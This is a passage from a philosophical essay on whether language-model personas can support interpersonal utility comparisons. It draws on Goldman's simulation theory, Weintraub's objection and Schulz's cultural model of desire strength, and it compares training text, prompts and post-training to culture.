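The reliability of imagining yourself in another person's state depends on how similar your two minds are. If you imagine being as hungry as Adam, but your hunger works differently from his, you will get the wrong answer. Goldman suggested that natural selection has made people similar enough, but conceded that firm scientific evidence for this would be hard to get.

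Whether a network meets this condition depends on whom it is simulating. A network simulating the real Adam is much less like him than Eve is. It has no body and learned about people from text, so we can't assume that its reactions resemble his. But if it is simulating the persona Adam, the simulation and its target are the same thing, so they can't differ. The shared-model argument is therefore strongest when it concerns only the personas.

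However, a person who compares Adam's desire with Eve's imagines each in turn, then judges which is stronger while remembering both. A network that plays Adam and Eve in separate conversations can't do this, so the experimenter has to compare two numbers, each produced without access to the other conversation.

Even a comparison within one mind may assume a common scale instead of discovering one. Gandjour describes a dispute over Donald Davidson's proposal that anyone who interprets another person's behaviour is already comparing that person with themselves. Ruth Weintraub replied that interpretation forces us to attribute the same scale to everyone, but doesn't show that one person's preference is really as strong as another's. Gandjour applies the same criticism to the rates that Harsanyi used to convert people's utilities into a common unit. If a network had learned to interpret all its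 characters on one scale because this made them easier to predict, Weintraub's objection would apply to it too.

It is also uncertain whether networks simulate people in Goldman's sense. Gandjour contrasts simulation with the view that people understand each other by applying a theory. On that view, you can predict without imagining any disgust that Adam will send back the tomato soup, because you know that people send back food they find repulsive. These two ways of understanding people closely match Harsanyi's two ways of estimating V.

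A network might use simulation, theory, or a mixture of the two. If it applies generalisations about clam lovers, it could predict Adam's choices without representing the strength of his desire in a form that it also uses for Eve's. The partial transfer of Gilg and colleagues' probes suggests that the network represents some personas' preferences in a similar form, but it doesn't show which method the network used to arrive at them.

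### Culture may set the strength of desires

Schulz finds several gaps in the evolutionary reasoning behind Goldman's suggestion. One is that things that are broadly similar can still differ a lot. Leaves on a sugar maple are usually about 4.5 inches across, but some are 3 inches and others 6. If utility scales varied as much, one person's scale could be twice as large as another's, which is enough to leave the harder version of the six-citizen example undecided.

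Evolution can also produce more than one solution to the same problem. Tibetan highlanders, for example, seem to produce haemoglobin differently from other populations. Common ancestry is also poor evidence that people share a trait they learn. Schulz thinks people probably learn from their culture how intensely to want things, as well as what to want. A child who grows up with Stoic or Buddhist teachings about restraint may come to want things less intensely than one who hears how the biblical Jacob tore his clothes in grief and refused to be comforted. Schulz admits that the two children may only learn to express their desires differently, but thinks it plausible that the desires differ too.

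Culture can also make people more alike. Schulz shows this with a computer model in which ten families settle an area, each with a farming method and a utility scale picked at random from 100 possibilities. The method and scale of the family that farms best become the society's founding myth. In each generation, better farmers are more likely to have children. The children start with their parents' habits, with small random changes, and then move closer to the myth.

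In this model, a family's utility scale has no effect on its success, but the scales still converge because they spread along with useful farming advice. They ended up between 70 and 80 in one run and between 25 and 35 in another. The scales varied more when people paid less attention to the myth's utility scale than to its farming advice, but the variation stayed low until people paid very little attention to the scale.

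Schulz concludes that comparisons are sometimes possible, and probably easier within a culture than between cultures. The model makes this idea precise but provides little independent evidence for it, because it assumes that everyone learns from the same myth. It also doesn't show how large the remaining differences among real people are.

### Do prompts and training text play the part of culture?

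A language model's training text includes things that Schulz thinks transmit utility scales, such as myths, stories and religious teachings. If a culture's scale shows in its stories, a network could learn it from them. But a child usually grows up in one culture or a few and adopts the scale found there, whereas a network learns to continue texts from thousands of cultures and predicts them better if it keeps those cultures distinct. Pre-training has no equivalent of the step in Schulz's model where everybody moves closer to one myth.

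The prompt is more like an upbringing. Describing a persona as the child of Stoics leads the network to use a particular part of its training, and may bring in the Stoics' scale along with their opinions. If so, Schulz's prediction should hold for personas too, and two simulated Americans should be easier to compare than a simulated American and a simulated Tibetan monk. An experimenter could test this by checking whether doses of steering have more similar effects on personas from the same culture. The citizen assembly contains only Americans, which should make its members easier to compare, but Democrats and Republicans may differ enough to count as separate cultures. Schulz acknowledges that the boundaries between cultures are hard to draw.

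Post-training is the closest parallel to the founding myth. Training useful traits into the Assistant could also give it a utility scale, even if nobody chose that scale. Intense emotions appear weaker after post-training, which may be an example of this. But it is unclear how much this training changes the scales of other personas.

Schulz warns that a company or government could use the tools of culture to shape people's utility scales, perhaps to make them more satisfied with their situation and less likely to vote for change. The developers of a language model have much more direct control over its personas. They could train every persona to react to the same gains and losses with the same intensity, which would make the personas' preferences easier to add up. But if the personas represented real citizens, the simulation would omit any real differences in how much those citizens care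 about the park, and the designer would be averaging intensities that the developers had chosen.
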